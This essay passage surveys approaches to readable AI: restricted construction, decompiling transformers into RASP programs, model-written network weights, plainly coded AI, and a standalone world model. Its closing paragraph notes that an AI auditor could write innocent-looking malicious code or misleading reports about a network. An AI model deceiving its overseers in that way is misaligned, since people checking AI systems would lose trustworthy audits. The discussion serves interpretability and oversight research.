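Other people who dislike giant matrices would accept a billion concepts if the learning algorithm stored them all in one known format. Each record might list the evidence for a concept and the decisions it affects. A person reading one record every ten seconds would need about 317 years to read them all, but a program could quickly find every record that depends on gender and affects a loan. This would be a big improvement on 175 billion unlabeled numbers. The search would still miss leaks like the one in the "sports" unit, so somebody would have to test the records as well as read them.

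### Restricting the method of construction

Security engineers have a different complaint. They usually make a program secure by restricting how people write it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. The coding rules of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, ban recursion and require nearly every loop to have a fixed limit. If a loop runs at most 1,000 times and each pass takes at most 50 steps, it will finish within 50,000 steps. A reviewer can be sure of this without understanding what the loop calculates. No method can tell for every possible program whether it will finish, so a reviewer who receives an arbitrary one may never find out.

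By analogy, developers should look for training methods that can only produce systems with the properties they want. This is a strong reply to Byrnes and 1a3orn because nobody would have to read everything the system knows. The knowledge could stay in an unreadable part as long as the design limited what that part could do.

Unlike "this loop finishes," "this system doesn't deceive anyone" has no exact definition, so it is hard to design a restriction that guarantees it. A restriction can also miss something, as concept bottleneck models show. Their answers depend only on the concept scores, as their designers required, but those scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. Nobody has yet proposed a restriction that would make a large language model safe and still let it learn as much.

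### Can a search find readable solutions?

Supporters of readable AI also argue that if researchers could fully interpret a network after training, they could write down what it does as a readable program. Such a program would therefore exist, and developers could try to build it directly, without training the network first.

But a program can exist without anybody being able to find it. A network made of simple on-off units is equivalent to a decision tree that branches on which units are on. With 64 units, there can be up to 18 billion billion combinations, and an algorithm that grows trees from data would be very unlikely to find the right tree.

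Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested how often small trained transformers contain a readable program. They rewrote the transformers in a language whose operations mostly select and average information from different positions in a text. One such program finds the most common letter in "abaac" by averaging over the letters to get each one's share (0.6 for a, 0.2 each for b and c) and then picking the largest.

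The exact translation is far too long to read. With four attention heads per layer, it needs 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and about 550 million after twelve. The researchers therefore removed whatever had little effect on the output and replaced some of the remaining parts with standard operations. They accepted a program as faithful if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

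This often worked when the network could also handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, and failed when it couldn't. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks where it failed relied on something more tangled than a simple program. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) make extraction easier by pushing a specially designed transformer towards discrete values during training. Both papers deal with tasks that have a neat algorithm, like counting brackets, whereas what people know about tires has no such algorithm.

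Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, compared the two kinds of task. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks directly, without training or tools. For the arcade game Breakout, where a few rules are enough to play well, its three networks scored 307, 514 and 550, against 25 for a trained network reported in earlier work, though that network was probably badly tuned. Handwritten digits went much worse:

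| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Weights written by GPT-6 Astra, average of three runs | 49.6% |
| Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same shape on 60,000 pictures | 96.7% |

The second method is also readable, since anybody can look at ten average pictures. Readable solutions exist for digits, but the unreadable one is much better.

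### Writing the system in plain code

A 2024 proposal for plainly coded AI would have language models write a system as ordinary code, one change at a time, with people and other models reviewing each change. Its supporters cite the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's developers raised its rating by more than 700 points, enough to win nearly every game against the old version, while the code stayed about the same length. But they made those gains before 2020, and then added a neural network.

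The supporters also estimate that a person who learned a concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would know about 10 million concepts. At eight hours a day, learning that many would take nearly 60 years. At 10 lines of code per concept, 10 million concepts would require 100 million lines, about the size of macOS. Writing that much doesn't sound impossible for a large team of AI programmers.

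Their own trial was less encouraging. They built a detector for one type of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network and 50% for guessing. Critics of hand-written AI often choose examples like this, such as counting the palm trees in a photograph, because the input is just millions of numbers. The trial didn't really avoid this problem, because its parts were neural networks too.

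Games with exact rules have gone better. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated Lehrach and colleagues' experiment with game rules written as code. At Connect Four, the code combined with a standard search beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1, and all the experiments together cost about two dollars. *Mind-Studio* (2026) tried the harder Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its programs predicted the next state correctly only 48.7% of the time, but that was up from 0.3% for *PoE-World* about a year earlier.

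### Ruthenis's standalone world model

In September 2025, Ruthenis published a more ambitious plan, which is to build a readable model of the world that has no goals of its own. People could use the model to solve problems such as how to align more powerful AI.

The method is again compression, with a program searching for the shortest description of a huge amount of data, measured in a language people understand, such as Python. The program could invent its own notation, but would first have to define it in Python. Defining it as a neural network would make the description long, because every parameter adds to the length. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest definitions to be chains of small steps that a person can follow. The search could use any method, including neural networks, as long as its result was readable.

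The length penalty may be weaker than it looks. Writing out a network of 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes, and a trillion tokens of text take about 4,000 gigabytes. Including the network therefore makes the total description shorter if it shortens the rest by more than 0.4% of the original text. Ruthenis would answer that the world consists of parts that people can understand separately, and that a description using those parts would be shorter still. Nobody knows whether that's true of everything a language model learns.

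Critics have also said that the plan needs a revolution in getting computers to write programs from data. They also argue that developers of ordinary networks will stay ahead because computing power grows much faster than the supply of researchers. One critic's "wild guess" was that a readable world model taken from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

The plan has three main tasks: learning abstractions from data, recognising familiar structures when their details change, and dividing raw data into sets that the first task can use. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) says that little work had been done on the last of these. As of late March 2026, Ruthenis's page on the forum LessWrong listed nothing newer than the fourth part of the series, from September 2025. There may be unpublished results, because Ruthenis planned to keep any powerful compression methods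 private.

### Do automated readers change what counts as too large?

Much of the case against readability depends on the reader being human. Two thousand novels are too many for a person to read, but a language model could read them quickly.

Goworek and colleagues gave one of GPT-6 Astra's Breakout networks to two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, and asked each to translate it into Python without running the network. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two of the network's units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there; the network uses no information about the bricks.

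This network was easy to read because another model had written it as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. When the researchers trained networks on new games in the usual way, Astra mostly identified where things were on the board but missed how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly identified stepping on a mole as the way to hit it. The player has to stand there and choose to do nothing. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would need to know this kind of rule.

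Automated readers also have to be trustworthy. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and a capable AI could presumably do the same in code or in a report about a network. A translation into Python is safer than a written report because anyone can run it alongside the network and compare their answers. Breakout has few enough typical positions for 49,189 tests to be convincing, but a language model can receive far more texts than anyone could test.
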